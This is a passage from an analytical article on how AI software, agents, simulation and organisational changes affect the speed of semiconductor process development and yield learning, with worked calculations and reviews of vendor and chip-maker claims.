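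Rathei doesn't say how long this took. The article puts the time from wafer start to wafer test at 60 to 120 days, so if the machine was halfway through the process, the wait was one to two months. Copying a small log file to a central database would have avoided the whole wait, which faster analysis would not have shortened.

Development teams also have fewer wafers to compare. If only two wafers in a lot of 24 have the ring, and each step divides the lot evenly and at random among four chambers, the two have a 22 percent chance of sharing a chamber at any one step. Over 1,000 steps, they would share a chamber about 217 times by chance. Good wafers from the same chambers would be evidence against some of those chambers, but a chamber with an intermittent fault can still produce mostly good wafers.

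The division usually isn't random. If four-chamber machines always take wafers in order, wafers 3, 7, 11 and so on go through the third chamber every time. Commonality analysis would then point equally to the third chamber of every such machine. Melvin Lee Wei Heng of the software maker Onto Innovation described to Semiconductor Engineering a newer method, wafer fingerprinting, that identifies each process step down to the individual wafer. Shuffling the wafers between steps gives each step its own sequence, which makes this possible.

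Engineers could avoid the problem by testing each possible cause in a planned experiment. Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis*, consider this impractical while a process is still being developed, because there are too many settings to vary. They say fab-wide diagnosis still depends heavily on experts who work case by case.

The two researchers were also part of a team at IBM that tried to learn causes from the histories of 787 wafers at a research fab in Albany, New York. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, describe how. Their software turns the name of each machine and recipe into a set of numbers, so that similar steps get similar numbers. This lets it learn from related experiments even when only one wafer got a particular treatment. A model then predicts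 the density of defects from the steps a wafer has been through so far, and each step gets a score:

score of a step = predicted defect density after the step − predicted defect density before it

If the prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.35 defects per square centimetre at one etch (invented values), that etch gets a score of 0.15. The scores for all the steps add up to the total change in the prediction, so an engineer can plot them along a wafer's route and look for jumps.

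In one wafer with many defects, the two largest jumps came at machines where the wafer had waited unusually long. Long waits can harm exposed surfaces, so this is a reasonable lead, and Miyaguchi and colleagues call the waits potential causes. Confirming them would take an experiment in which some wafers wait and others don't. The basic model's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the measured defects, so they accounted for about 37 percent of the variation. Adding more process data and tuning the model raised the correlation to 0.87 and the share of variation accounted for to about 76 percent. The team doesn't report how long an expert would have needed to find the same two waits.

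A prediction made partway along the route has to assume something about the remaining steps. The original method in effect sets them to zero, which can distort the scores. The later method from Idé and Miyaguchi instead assumes that the remaining steps go as well as possible. A step's score is then the amount by which it worsens the best result still achievable, so damage that later steps can repair adds little to the score.

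### Language models and agents

Language models can also read reports, alarms and images together and suggest a cause in plain words. *SemiFA* uses four AI agents to write a failure report in 48 seconds. One describes the pattern, and another combines that description with machine alarms and the five most similar past cases to propose causes. For instance, it could link a ring to an alarm about drifting plasma power, as in chamber C. The other two estimate how serious the fault is and suggest changes to the recipe.

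The system named the type of defect correctly in about 129 of 140 test images, but this is weak evidence that it can find causes. About a third of its 930 images are synthetic, and a language model wrote all the accompanying explanations, which an engineer checked for plausibility. The images came from public collections or a simulator, so there was no way to compare the system's answers with what engineers found when they opened a real machine.

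*WaferSAGE* (2026) asks a model to say, from the wafer map alone, which of six equipment categories is most likely at fault. It grades answers partly by whether they contain required keywords. Correctly answering "etching" would help somewhat with the ring, but the map doesn't record which chamber treated the wafer, so the model would need the lot's history to identify chamber C.

*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a program that helps engineers investigate chip failures. In one example, an engineer has found a cavity in a chip's plastic packaging and asks what to do next. The program classifies the question, searches past cases and proposes further steps.

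Semiconductor Engineering describes a case in which a fab's yield dropped suddenly after the developer of the test program had left the company. Engineers at Emerson Test & Measurement used a language model to help decipher the program. It didn't provide all the answers, but it gave them a way to understand the data, and they continued the investigation from there.

An agent also needs permission to reach the data. Samsung engineers who debug new chips work across three strictly separate networks, and a person has to make every transfer between them, according to *An AI Agent Framework with Elasticsearch for Scalable Post-Silicon Debug Automation*, by Lee, Jang and colleagues. Even an agent that analyses a file in a minute would have to wait for someone to move it. The memory maker Micron gives its agents access to approved data through controlled connections, according to SEMICON Taiwan's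 *Micron's AI Transformation Journey*. Its engineers can then state a goal and leave the agents to assemble the information.

### What software makers claim

PDF Solutions, which sells yield software as well as the electron-beam machines described earlier, makes the boldest claims. It advertises learning rates up to twice as high and ramp times up to 50 percent shorter. Elsewhere on the same page, it says learning rates rise by "up to 200% or more", which would mean at least a tripling. The company doesn't define "learning rate", name a baseline or describe a case, although it has worked on more than 100 ramps since 1999 and presumably has the data.

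By the industry roadmap's figures for 2001, a fab could not double its learning cycles even if it spent no time tracing and fixing faults. It would complete 14.6 cycles a year instead of 8.6, an increase of 70 percent. The same edition's projections for 2016 make a doubling possible, because faults take up more of the year, but a fab would have to cut the time spent on them by about three-quarters.

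PDF Solutions could also raise the learning rate by getting more information from each cycle. The service it advertises includes its own test chips and engineers, and a better test chip can reveal several faults in one run. If so, faster analysis would explain only part of the increase.

PDF Solutions' work with Renesas is better documented. Yu, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Expediting manufacturing safe launch with Big Data AI/ML analytic solutions*, say that engineers usually look at only 3 to 5 percent of the data and spend much of their time aligning data. The software is supposed to search all of it and automate 90 percent of the analysis. In one example, it detected that chips were failing near the edge of the wafer and linked this to the transistors' threshold voltage, the voltage at which they switch on. An engineer would still have to find out which process step shifted that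 voltage.

Yu and colleagues write that launching a new product can take months or years of engineers' time, but don't report how long a launch took before and after Renesas adopted the software. The journal version, *Expediting Manufacturing Launch Using Integrated Data With AI/ML Analytic Solutions* (Yu, Martin and colleagues, 2025), adds machine-learning methods and also has three examples, on yield, test time and quality, but its abstract gives no launch times either. These launches are of new chips, which a company may make with a process already in production, so launch times wouldn't directly measure how fast a new node develops.

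According to the slides from Renesas, the software summarizes raw data 40 times faster than a conventional relational database, so a 40-minute summary would take one minute. This is the only speed comparison in the slides. They also mention savings of "weeks of engineering effort", but don't give an example or the number of engineers involved. If ten engineers each save two days, that adds up to four working weeks of effort, but the project may finish only two days sooner.

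Other software makers give fewer details. Synopsys says its Fab.da software enables a faster production ramp and lists "no false alarms" among its benefits, which would be very unusual for software that checks thousands of machines. In *Applying machine learning methods to accelerate advanced process node yield ramp*, Siemens promises a rapid ramp from using a database of risky chip patterns. Neither company gives a figure for the improvement.

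Synopsys' *Enhancing Chip Yield Through Machine-Learning-Driven Test Analytics Technology* says that test engineers normally see results only after a machine has tested the whole wafer, which can take from many minutes to a day. It says a system from the test equipment maker Advantest can turn the data into usable information in milliseconds. The speed matters most during the test itself, for example if a faulty probe is rejecting good chips, and it saves at most a day in an experiment that has already taken months.

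### What chip makers report

Combe (2025), in *Smart manufacturing at Micron*, reports that the company cut its time to market by 50 percent and saves a million work hours a year, based on internal data from 2016 to 2025. Micron changed much else in those nine years, and Combe, who works in its marketing department, doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the other changes.

The 50 percent figure also seems to be older than today's AI agents. *The Role of AI in Manufacturing* (Chavet, 2023) gives the same reduction for Micron's operations in Singapore, but for the time needed to ramp up a new product. In an earlier announcement, Micron credited a 50 percent shorter ramp to data analysis done with its equipment suppliers. Time to market normally includes development as well as the ramp. In a hypothetical case where development takes 24 months and the ramp takes six, halving the ramp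 brings a product to full volume only 10 percent sooner.

Micron's MicronCraft software simulates how a defect forms and works backwards from its shape to the step that produced it. This makes root-cause analysis about 20 times faster, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *AI-Powered Smart Quality Ecosystem*, the abstract of a talk by a Micron director. The abstract is about high-volume production and doesn't say how long the analysis took before.

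A vice-president at SK hynix, another memory maker, says in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) that AI has cut processing times by more than half in areas such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis. TrendForce reported that the company was still testing how well AI agents worked in production. SK hynix has reportedly tied some employees' performance targets to successfully introducing AI software, which gives them a reason to report good results.

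TSMC's most concrete figure comes from a change to its test circuits that has little to do with AI. It replaced large, disorderly layouts with small, regular ones so that its research teams can locate faults more easily. By September 2025, this had made failure analysis over 70 percent more efficient on average. If that means teams can analyze 1.7 cases in the time one used to take, each case takes about 41 percent less time. TSMC says the change also shortens the learning curve for new processes, but does not say by how many days.

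TSMC is vaguer about AI. Its *Intelligent Operations* says that advanced algorithms optimize the learning curve of its leading-edge processes, and its *Engineering Performance Optimization* describes automatic fault detection and diagnosis. According to Industry Asia Pacific's *TSMC deploys NVIDIA accelerated computing and AI in fabs*, TSMC is also introducing NVIDIA's image-recognition software to classify defects. The software is supposed to need less retraining when process conditions change, which would be useful in development, where conditions change all the time.

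Samsung (2026) says its agents analyse unexpected changes in yield and recommend what to check next. It reports a 50 percent time saving in analog circuit design but does not report one for manufacturing.

| Source | Claim | What was timed, and against what | Development or production | Who measured | Calendar time to a target yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF Solutions | Learning up to 2× faster, ramp up to 50% shorter | Ramp time; no baseline | Both | PDF Solutions | Percentage only |
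| Yu | Data summaries 40× faster | Summarizing raw data, against a relational database | Production | Not stated | No |
| Yu and colleagues (2024) | Faster product launches | No before-and-after times | New products | No measurement | No |
| Synopsys, on Fab.da | Faster ramp | Nothing | Production | No measurement | No |
| Synopsys, on test data | Milliseconds instead of up to a day | Wait for usable test data | Production | Not stated | No |
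| Siemens | Rapid ramp | Nothing | Both | No measurement | No |
| Combe | Time to market 50% shorter | Product launches; internal data, 2016–2025 | New products | Micron | Percentage only |
| SEMICON Taiwan, on Micron | Cause tracing about 20× faster | Root-cause analysis; no baseline | Production | Micron | No |
| Asia Business Daily, on SK hynix | Over 50% less time | Maintenance and defect analysis; no baseline | Production | SK hynix | No |
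| TSMC | Over 70% more efficient | Failure analysis, against the old test circuits | Both | TSMC | No |
| Samsung | Causes found quickly | Nothing in manufacturing | Production | No measurement | No |
| *SemiFA* | Report in 48 seconds | Writing a report, against hours in earlier literature | Laboratory test | The system's developer | No |

### Why saving hours may not save days

If software cuts a 10-hour analysis to one hour, it shortens a 90-day (2,160-hour) learning cycle by 0.4 percent. If an engineer works on the analysis eight hours a day, the nine hours saved would shorten the cycle by a little more than a day, or 1.25 percent. Over ten such cycles in a row, the project would save about 11 days in two and a half years.

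The saving is larger if the software also removes a wait. Guy Cortez of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that companies in a supply chain can spend a week sending data files back and forth, which a shared system would avoid. The next table shows how different savings would shorten a 90-day cycle. The two rows for Micron's 20-fold speedup use invented starting times, because Micron doesn't give the actual figure.

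| What the software speeds up | Before | After | Reduction in a 90-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 10 hours | 1 hour | 0.4% |
| An overnight download | 12 hours | Minutes | 0.6% |
| Waiting for a wafer's test data | 1 day | Under a second | 1.1% |
| Exchanging files between companies | 7 days | 1 day | 6.7% |
| Tracing a cause 20× faster, short case | 2 days | 2.4 hours | 2.1% |
| Tracing a cause 20× faster, long case | 14 days | 17 hours | 14.8% |

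The same 20-fold speedup saves seven times as much time in the long case as in the short one. Some production teams are probably closer to the short case already. Marc Hutner of Siemens said a number of his customers aim to analyse certain test data within hours or a day of the test. A development team with scattered records and a new kind of fault may need weeks, so it has more to gain, provided the delay comes from searching data rather than waiting for another measurement.

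### Catching a fault before it ruins the next lot

The best argument for fast analysis is that it can save wafers still in the fab, which these percentages don't measure. Suppose chamber C etches the contacts on day 40 of a 120-day run. If the team discovers the ring at the final test and needs two days to trace it, a replacement lot starts on day 122 and finishes on day 242. If the team instead finds the shallow holes by measurement on day 41 and again needs two days, the replacement finishes on day 163, 79 days sooner.

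Most of that gain comes from measuring early. If tracing the early fault took 14 days instead of two, the replacement lot would finish on day 175, still 67 days ahead. But the software also helps detect faults early. No engineer can watch the sensor readings from every chamber around the clock, but a program can, and it may detect the drift before anyone measures a hole.

Tracing the fault quickly matters more for lots that haven't reached the chamber yet. Suppose an important lot reaches the chamber every 30 days, after 40 days of processing, and has to be started again if it is lost. If the team traces the fault in one hour instead of ten, there is a 1.25 percent chance that the lot would have arrived in those nine hours, so the expected saving is 1.25 percent of 40 days, or 12 hours. If the team takes one day instead of ten, the chance of saving the lot is 30 percent and the expected saving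 is 12 days.

Once commonality analysis points to chamber C, the fab can send wafers to the other three chambers while engineers look for proof. A quick answer is therefore valuable even if it's uncertain, as long as false alarms are rare. If the fab shut down all 40 chambers flagged by chance, wafers would wait longer in queues.

The documented cases come from production. Rathei described one to Semiconductor Engineering in which fast analysis identified all the material that might be affected and saved about 3,000 wafers. He sells such software and doesn't say how fast the analysis was or how long it would otherwise have taken. At the 50 experimental wafers a day that Jamiolkowski mentioned, 3,000 wafers would be enough for two months of experiments.

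The chip designer MediaTek said it saved $9 million in six months by pinpointing 35 incidents on its production lines, or about $257,000 per incident. Its engineers had adapted a language-processing model to find unusual chips in wafer maps. Neither company reports how many days it saved, and saving a production wafer is worth money even if no project finishes sooner.

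## Setting up experiments, reviewing results and approving the next step

Software may point to a likely cause within minutes, but nothing changes on the wafers until someone has planned the next experiment, prepared the fab for it and approved it. This setup is slow mainly because of paperwork and signatures. Once the lot is in the fab, it may be put on hold several times until an engineer decides whether it should continue, and these holds last longer when the right engineer is away. At much longer intervals, managers decide whether the whole process is ready for its next phase, based on evidence that can take months to collect.

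### Setting up an experiment at Intel

Rastogi (1999), in *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment*, traced how engineers set up experiments at D2, an Intel development fab in Santa Clara, California. D2 was developing two generations of flash memory and making Pentium II processors for sale. Setting up an experiment took two days to a week and making a chip took about eight weeks, so setup was 3 to 11 percent of the combined time.

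The engineer who wanted the experiment wrote a plan for splitting the lot, sometimes on a scrap of paper. A technician in process integration turned the plan into a route, the list of steps the lot would follow. Other people then had to assign masks, prepare recipes, set measurement limits and enter the changes in the fab's automation system.

| Task | Work involved | Time allowed or spent waiting |
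|---|---|---|
| Turning the plan into a route | Not given | Two days requested, but often only one available |
| Getting approval for an unusual lithography step | Not given | Up to a day |
| Entering a change in the automation system | Half an hour | Two days allowed, usually less than one |
| Setting limits for the measurements | About an hour, or 30 to 40 hours with new charts | Not given |
| Committee review | A two-hour meeting | Held once a week, with the result a day or two later |

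Rastogi found that the paperwork was in a queue or awaiting signatures for much of the time. A new specification could need signatures from four fabs, because Intel kept its factories identical. The integration group was responsible for getting experiments started but had to keep asking other departments for approvals.

The review committee met on Wednesday afternoons. If experiments had become ready at random times, they would have waited three and a half days on average for the meeting. A meeting every weekday would have cut the wait to less than a day without any new software. In practice, people worked towards the deadline, and technicians often received requests on Tuesday morning.

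Engineers had to repeat the whole procedure whenever they changed an experiment. If each change depended on the result of the previous one, three changes could add as much as three weeks to an experiment that needed eight weeks of wafer time.

Rastogi traced many of the signatures to years of piecemeal responses to problems, and thought they served to spread the blame if something went wrong. She recommended removing the unnecessary ones, moving the forms online and letting engineers enter more of their own experiments. She doesn't report how much time these changes would have saved. Fabs have surely replaced much of the paper in the 27 years since the study, but getting a signature can take just as long online.

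Some of the checking is worthwhile. An unusual measurement from an experiment can look like a machine fault, and the monitoring system may then shut the machine down. Experimental lots are also easy to process wrongly. One person Bohn interviewed estimated that as many as a third of them were.

When a mistake is discovered only after eight weeks of processing, five extra days of checks save time on average if they reduce the risk of a mistake by more than about 9 percentage points (5 ÷ 56). For a 120-day process, a reduction of just over 4 points is enough.

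### Giving development lots priority

Rastogi also simulated the seven lithography machines that printed D2's five most critical layers. Development lots made up about a tenth of the work, so moving them to the front of the queue barely delayed production lots. The table gives the average wait each time a lot came to these machines. In the last two rows, the fab reserves certain machines mainly for the layers that most experiments need.

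| Rule | Wait for development lots (hours) | Wait for production lots (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Development lots first | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Lots in the earliest phase of development run only by day | 25.6 | 7.4 |
| Some machines reserved, first come, first served | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Some machines reserved, development lots first | 4.1 | 5.5 |

Rastogi recommended the combination in the last row, and D2's industrial engineers had also come to favour reserving machines this way. But in her averages, both kinds of lot waited longer with this combination than with priority alone.

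In the simulation, priority saved 2.1 hours per layer, or 10.5 hours over five layers, which is less than 1 percent of eight weeks. The saving in the real fab may have been larger, because real lots waited about 10 to 13 hours at these machines, compared with 3 to 8 hours in the model. Waits in the model were shorter partly because the student version of the simulation software couldn't handle as many wafers as D2 did.

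The daytime rule was meant to save machine time. Before processing a whole lot, operators run a single wafer to check the settings. Rastogi assumed that this check would occupy a machine for 40 minutes with an engineer present and 150 minutes without one. But lots that arrived in the evening had to wait until morning, and the average development lot lost about 20 more hours at each layer, or more than four days over five layers.

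### Lots on hold

At D2, some experiments came with a message that put the lot on hold at the lithography machine until someone acknowledged it.

Suppose engineers are present for 10 hours a day and decide as soon as a lot needs them. A lot that stops at a random hour has a 14-in-24 chance of finding nobody there, and in that case it waits seven hours on average:

average wait = (14 ÷ 24) × 7 hours = 4.1 hours

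Ten such holds add 41 hours, or about 1.7 days. If the engineers also take weekends off, the delay more than triples, because a wafer lot that stops on Friday evening waits until Monday.

| When engineers are present | Average wait per hold (hours) | Delay from ten holds (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours a day, Monday to Friday | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 hours a day, every day | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 16 hours a day, every day | 1.3 | 0.6 |
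| Around the clock | 0 | 0 |

Longer hours don't help, though, when the engineer needs another measurement or a colleague's opinion before deciding.

Engineers can avoid some holds by deciding in advance which results will let a lot continue. D2's lithography group drew up a standard format for experiments that required the message for the measuring step to include the criteria for judging the lot. If a line width fell within the stated range, a technician could presumably let the lot continue without calling anyone. The departments involved took two months to agree on the format.

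Long holds can also be missing from a fab's statistics. D2 limited the number of experimental wafers in the fab, but lots on long-term hold didn't count towards the limit, so an engineer could put one lot on hold to make room for another. D2 also excluded this hold time from the lot's cycle time, so its recorded cycle times left out some of the longest delays.

### Night shifts at TSMC

Companies can avoid overnight waits by having engineers work at night. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), TSMC's former head of research and development recalls explaining to American chip makers why his company was faster. A generation took about six learning cycles around the time of the 130 nm node, and he told them that TSMC's experimental wafers moved three times as fast as theirs because his engineers worked three shifts instead of one.

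He admits that the factor of three was exaggerated because night shifts aren't very effective. The schedules he mentions imply a smaller advantage. His rivals needed two years per generation and TSMC needed 12 to 18 months. At six cycles per generation, each cycle took his rivals four months and TSMC two to three, so TSMC was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Some of that advantage probably came from faster repairs, since TSMC would call in an equipment engineer at two in the morning while an American fab might wait until the next day.

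In 2014 TSMC had a larger programme of this kind, called Night Hawk, for its 10 nm process. *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014) reports that more than 400 researchers worked in three shifts, with 30 percent more base pay and 50 percent larger bonuses than their colleagues. TSMC wanted to overtake Intel within two years and planned to start production in 2016. In March 2016 it still planned to begin ramping up production in the second half of the year, according to *Moore's Law Slowing?* (McLellan, 2016), so the project seemed to be roughly on schedule.

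TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.P. Chyn, gave a much less favourable account in October 2026. According to UDN's *台積電秦永沛首揭40奈米挫折 成立夜鷹部隊半年宣告失敗*, he told students that the company had declared Night Hawk a failure after half a year, because research depends on brains rather than labour. He didn't name the year or the node, so he may have meant an earlier attempt under the same name.

If Chyn meant the 2014 programme, the night shifts ended by early 2015, well before the 10 nm ramp. At about 60 days per run, half a year allows only three full learning cycles. TSMC has not published how many cycles the team completed or how long it spent on each.

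Even with those figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the night shifts, because the programme also brought higher pay and the direct attention of TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang. Chiang's account suggests that TSMC's researchers were already working three shifts years earlier, so the programme may not have replaced an ordinary working day. Overtaking Intel would also be weak evidence that the night shifts worked. AnandTech's *IFS Reborn as Intel Foundry* notes that Intel had serious trouble with its own 10 nm process, and the two companies' node names don't refer to the same dimensions.

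Chyn's explanation is still plausible. Night staff can release a lot or restart a machine, but it's harder to hand over unfinished reasoning at the end of a shift. He thinks TSMC gained more from having research and factory teams work together for longer before a new process enters production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Forms Task Force to Accelerate 2nm Chip Production* reports that TSMC planned to move 700 employees from its Taichung fabs for 2 nm.

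TSMC also expects to develop its later A10 node in 22 months instead of 28, according to a press report summarized in IT之家's *28 → 22 个月*. The report credits earlier involvement of suppliers, equipment testing close to TSMC's fabs and new research centres. These changes could shorten several parts of the learning cycle, so the six-month reduction can't be counted as time saved on decisions.

### When one lot isn't enough evidence

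In the plants that Bohn studied, the data from one lot were often too noisy to support a quick decision. He repeatedly drew two random groups of 12 wafers from the same production lot and compared them as if one had received a new treatment. Because neither had, any difference between them was noise. He then calculated how often this noise would hide a real improvement if engineers simply chose the treatment with the higher average yield.

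With this rule, someone guessing would miss half of all improvements. Plant A was the only plant where the chance of missing a 3 percent gain (such as an increase in yield from 60 to 61.8 percent) was below 20 percent, and only after the process had been running for about three and a half years.

| Plant and age of the process | Chance of missing a 3% gain with one lot | Lots needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% gain |
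|---|---|---|
| A, 1.5 years | 36% | 148 |
| A, 3.5 years | 18.5% | 41 |
| B, age unknown | 40.5% | 630 |
| C, 1 year | 40% | 444 |
| C, 3 years | 28.5% | 184 |
| F, 1 year | 37% | 365 |
| G, not yet qualified | 24.5% | 50 |

The number of lots needed falls with the square of the effect, so detecting a 3 percent gain takes about a ninth as many lots as detecting a 1 percent gain, or about five lots in the best case and 70 in the worst. If the fab can start them together, five lots take little longer than one. But 70 lots contain 1,750 wafers, and just starting them would take five weeks at Jamiolkowski's 50 experimental wafers a day.

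Suppose the engineers at plant A, a year and a half into production, test ten changes with one lot each. Five would each raise the yield by 3 percent, and five would each lower it by 3 percent. With a 36 percent error rate, the engineers adopt 3.2 of the good changes and 1.8 of the bad ones on average, for a net gain of about 4 percent. With perfect information, they would gain about 15 percent. A faster review of the same data would get them to 4 percent sooner, but they would need more wafers or less noise to get closer to 15 percent.

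These were production plants in the 1990s, where most improvements after the first year were between 0.5 and 3 percent. Early in development, noise tends to be greater, but so are the improvements. If a change doubles the yield, one lot may be enough to show it. Repeated lots matter most later, when engineers are trying to gain the last few percentage points.

Bohn also recommends measuring the cause directly, such as by counting failed contacts, instead of waiting for its effect on yield.

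### Reviews between phases

At a phase review, managers decide whether to commit more wafers, machines and customers to a process. They need to know whether test chips meet the targets for yield, speed and power, and whether different machines and lots give similar results. They also need evidence that the chips will last.

The process must also keep working when its settings drift slightly. Chiang told the Computer History Museum about an inexperienced engineer at TSMC who chose transistor settings that met every requirement but never checked the effect of small drifts. A single good lot can't show that effect, so engineers have to run lots with settings on both sides of the target.

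Customers depend on these decisions because they start designing chips before the process is finished. They work from a design kit, a set of rules and models for the process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that version 0.9 of the kit for TSMC's A14 node was ready in 2026. TSMC plans to begin risk production, the first limited production for customers, in the second half of 2027 and volume production a year later. If TSMC changed the process substantially after releasing the kit, customers might have to redo their designs.

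Tests of how long chips last are hard to hurry. In a common one, 231 packaged chips from three lots run at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks, and none may fail. Heat speeds up many kinds of wear, by a factor that engineers usually estimate with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ normal temperature − 1 ÷ test temperature)]

Temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the kind of wear being tested. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical assumption, and the chip normally runs at 55 °C, the test speeds up wear by a factor of about 78, so six weeks of testing represent almost nine years of use.

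According to the same equation, raising the test temperature to about 139 °C would halve the test time. But a hotter test may damage the chip or its packaging in ways that never happen in normal use, and other kinds of wear respond differently to heat. Engineers therefore can't shorten the test much without making the result less reliable.

If wafers take 120 days, the stress test six weeks and the review another two weeks, managers decide after 176 days. Cutting the review to one day saves 13 days, or 7 percent. If the chips fail the stress test, engineers need new wafers and another six weeks of testing to prove that a fix works.

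A process can also pass reliability tests in development and then run into problems in high-volume production, as happened with TSMC's 180 nm node. TSMC had adopted a new insulating material that could be spun onto the wafer as a liquid. When the problems appeared, engineers worked through Christmas and the Chinese New Year to put the old material back, and the node was late. Chiang thinks the new material shrank differently when heated, which caused stress in the chip.

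Small tests are also likely to miss rare faults. If one chip in 1,000 has a fault that the stress test would expose, there is a 79 percent chance that none of the 231 chips has it.

TSMC had worse trouble at 40 nm, which Chyn said nearly destroyed the company's reputation, according to UDN's *台積電研發夜班計畫半年喊停 秦永沛揭40奈米挫折*. The research team had handed the finished process to the factory, whose attempts to improve it made the problems worse. TSMC later concluded that its developers had tested the wrong range of conditions and, more importantly, that research and manufacturing had started working together too late. Approving the process sooner would only have made the problems appear earlier.

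### What AI could prepare or approve

AI could take over much of the work that Rastogi described. It could turn an engineer's plan into a route, find naming errors before they force someone to start over, and warn when an experimental setting would trigger an alarm. But if software prepared every experiment in minutes and the committee still met only on Wednesdays, the average experiment would wait three and a half days. To save that time, the fab would have to let some experiments start without a meeting, such as small recipe changes within limits that engineers have already approved.

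TSMC has publicly described using AI and accelerated computing mostly in other parts of the work. IT-Online's *TSMC uses Nvidia for design and manufacture* (2026) lists mask calculations, simulation, process control, scheduling and defect inspection, but not the approval or release of experiments.

Chyn said that TSMC can use AI to collect data and analyse equipment faults but that people must make the final judgement, according to World Journal's *台積曾有「夜鷹計畫」拚24小時研發 營運長秦永沛：半年就喊停*. He worries that a wrong decision by AI could ruin large numbers of wafers, and he worries even more that engineers will stop thinking for themselves.

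An AI system that releases lots from hold immediately would save the average wait of 4.1 hours, but it could also ruin wafers. If it wrongly releases a lot halfway through a 120-day process, the team loses 60 days. The system then saves time overall only if, for about every 350 lots it releases, it ruins fewer than one that an engineer would have saved. In a short loop, where a mistake might lose two days, the limit is about one in 12. Short loops are therefore a safer place to try automatic release, and a delay of a few hours is also a larger share of their total time.

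## Replacing wafers with simulation and better-chosen experiments

A team can also finish sooner by needing fewer learning cycles. Simulation lets engineers discard bad ideas before using wafers, and machine learning can help them choose which recipe to test next. Both have worked in published cases, but most of these involve a simulated process, a single process step, or a company that sells the software.

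### How many experiments a process needs

The 2005 roadmap's figure of 4,525 wafers to reach a 30 percent yield was based on one 25-wafer lot for each of 181 critical steps, a third of all the steps in the process. The ITRS projected 743 steps and 6,192 wafers for 2020. These were planning assumptions, and real processes now have more steps than the ITRS projected. Applying the same rule to the Semiconductor Industry Association's maximum of 1,400 steps gives about 11,700 wafers.

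The rule doesn't account for steps that affect one another. Testing every pair of the 181 critical steps, with one lot per pair, would take 16,290 lots, or more than 400,000 wafers. Just starting them would take 22 years at the 50 experimental wafers a day that Jamiolkowski mentioned. Engineers therefore rely on experience to decide which combinations to test, and they sometimes miss an important one.

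### Building wafers in software

Virtual fabrication software simulates the structures that a sequence of process steps will produce. Engineers enter the pattern for each mask and the details of each step, such as how thick a film is or how far an etch cuts downwards and sideways. The software then applies the steps in order to a three-dimensional model of a small piece of the wafer. Engineers can cut the model open anywhere and measure it after every step.

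The software is fast because it models how each step changes the structure's shape and leaves out most of the physics and chemistry. Cipriany, Jagannathan and colleagues chose this approach in *22nm Technology Yield Optimization Using Multivariate 3D Virtual Fabrication* because detailed simulations of a process chamber can't cover a whole process, and simulations of electrical behaviour usually cover only one transistor.

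These simplified descriptions have to be calibrated on real wafers before a team can trust the simulation. The team from IBM and Coventor first adjusted each step to match measurements from the fab. It then compared the model with electron-microscope images of a transistor cut in two directions, matching thicknesses and overall shapes before the curves at important corners. *Process Variation Analysis of Device Performance Using Virtual Fabrication* describes a similar approach for a 14 nm transistor, with a model calibrated on a limited number of wafers made with settings at the extremes of their ranges.

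A calibrated model can show how much variation a process tolerates. In the contact-hole experiment, suppose the film is 100 nanometres thick on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the etch would cut 110 nanometres deep on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 nanometres

A hole stops short if variation exceeds the 10-nanometre margin. The margin is two standard deviations, so about 2.3 percent of holes would fail. Etching 5 nanometres deeper would cut this to 0.13 percent but might damage the layer below.

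Engineers can study two independent variations without special software, but a real process has many that interact. David Fried, writing for SEMI, recommends Monte Carlo analysis, in which software runs a model of the process many times with random variations in the settings. He says it can simulate the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days.

The simulation can only include causes of failure that someone has thought of. A model of shapes wouldn't have predicted the dust in Rapidus's cleanroom. It probably wouldn't have predicted the problem with TSMC's new insulator at 180 nm either, which Chiang attributed to stress from heating. The model may also be wrong about the shapes if engineers try settings far from those used to calibrate it.

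### IBM's 22 nm process

Cipriany and colleagues used virtual fabrication to fix a problem with the silicon nitride cap that covers each transistor's gate. The cap must be thick enough to protect the gate while the fab grows crystals on either side of it, but thin enough for the fab to remove completely afterward. Any nitride left behind blocks the metal from reacting with the silicon underneath to form a good conductor.

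The thickness was hardest to get right where a gate crosses from one type of transistor to the other. Several masks have edges there, and small errors in aligning them left bumps in the cap. The team shifted the mask edges in the model and combined the errors as in the contact-hole example. The team found that the process would begin to fail at about two standard deviations of total error. If the errors follow a bell curve, they exceed that limit about one time in 22.

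The engineers then built some of these misalignments into test structures on real wafers. Each structure was a long, narrow gate that crossed the boundary repeatedly, so any nitride left behind would raise its resistance. The wafers showed about the same limit as the model.

Next, the team simulated many alternative positions for the mask edges. The best one produced an uneven cap even with perfectly aligned masks, although the original process had aimed for a flat one. The model predicted that the new design would tolerate errors of nearly four standard deviations. Wafers made with the new masks tolerated five, a larger improvement than the model had predicted.

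Cipriany and colleagues don't report how much time this saved. They still needed real wafers to check both the original design and the new one. The simulation could avoid only the rounds in between, when engineers might otherwise have made masks and wafers for worse designs.

### The nine-month claim

Jamiolkowski told Semiconductor Engineering that one customer had used virtual fabrication to cut nine months from its development cycle. The customer found a better way to combine the process steps and avoided several learning cycles. Nine months would be three cycles at Coventor's figure of three months per cycle, and 19 percent of the four years Jamiolkowski gave for getting a product to market.

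He didn't name the customer or explain how it calculated the saving. That calculation requires estimating how many cycles the project would have needed without the software. Later in the interview, he spoke of companies getting to market three to nine months faster, so nine months may be close to the best case.

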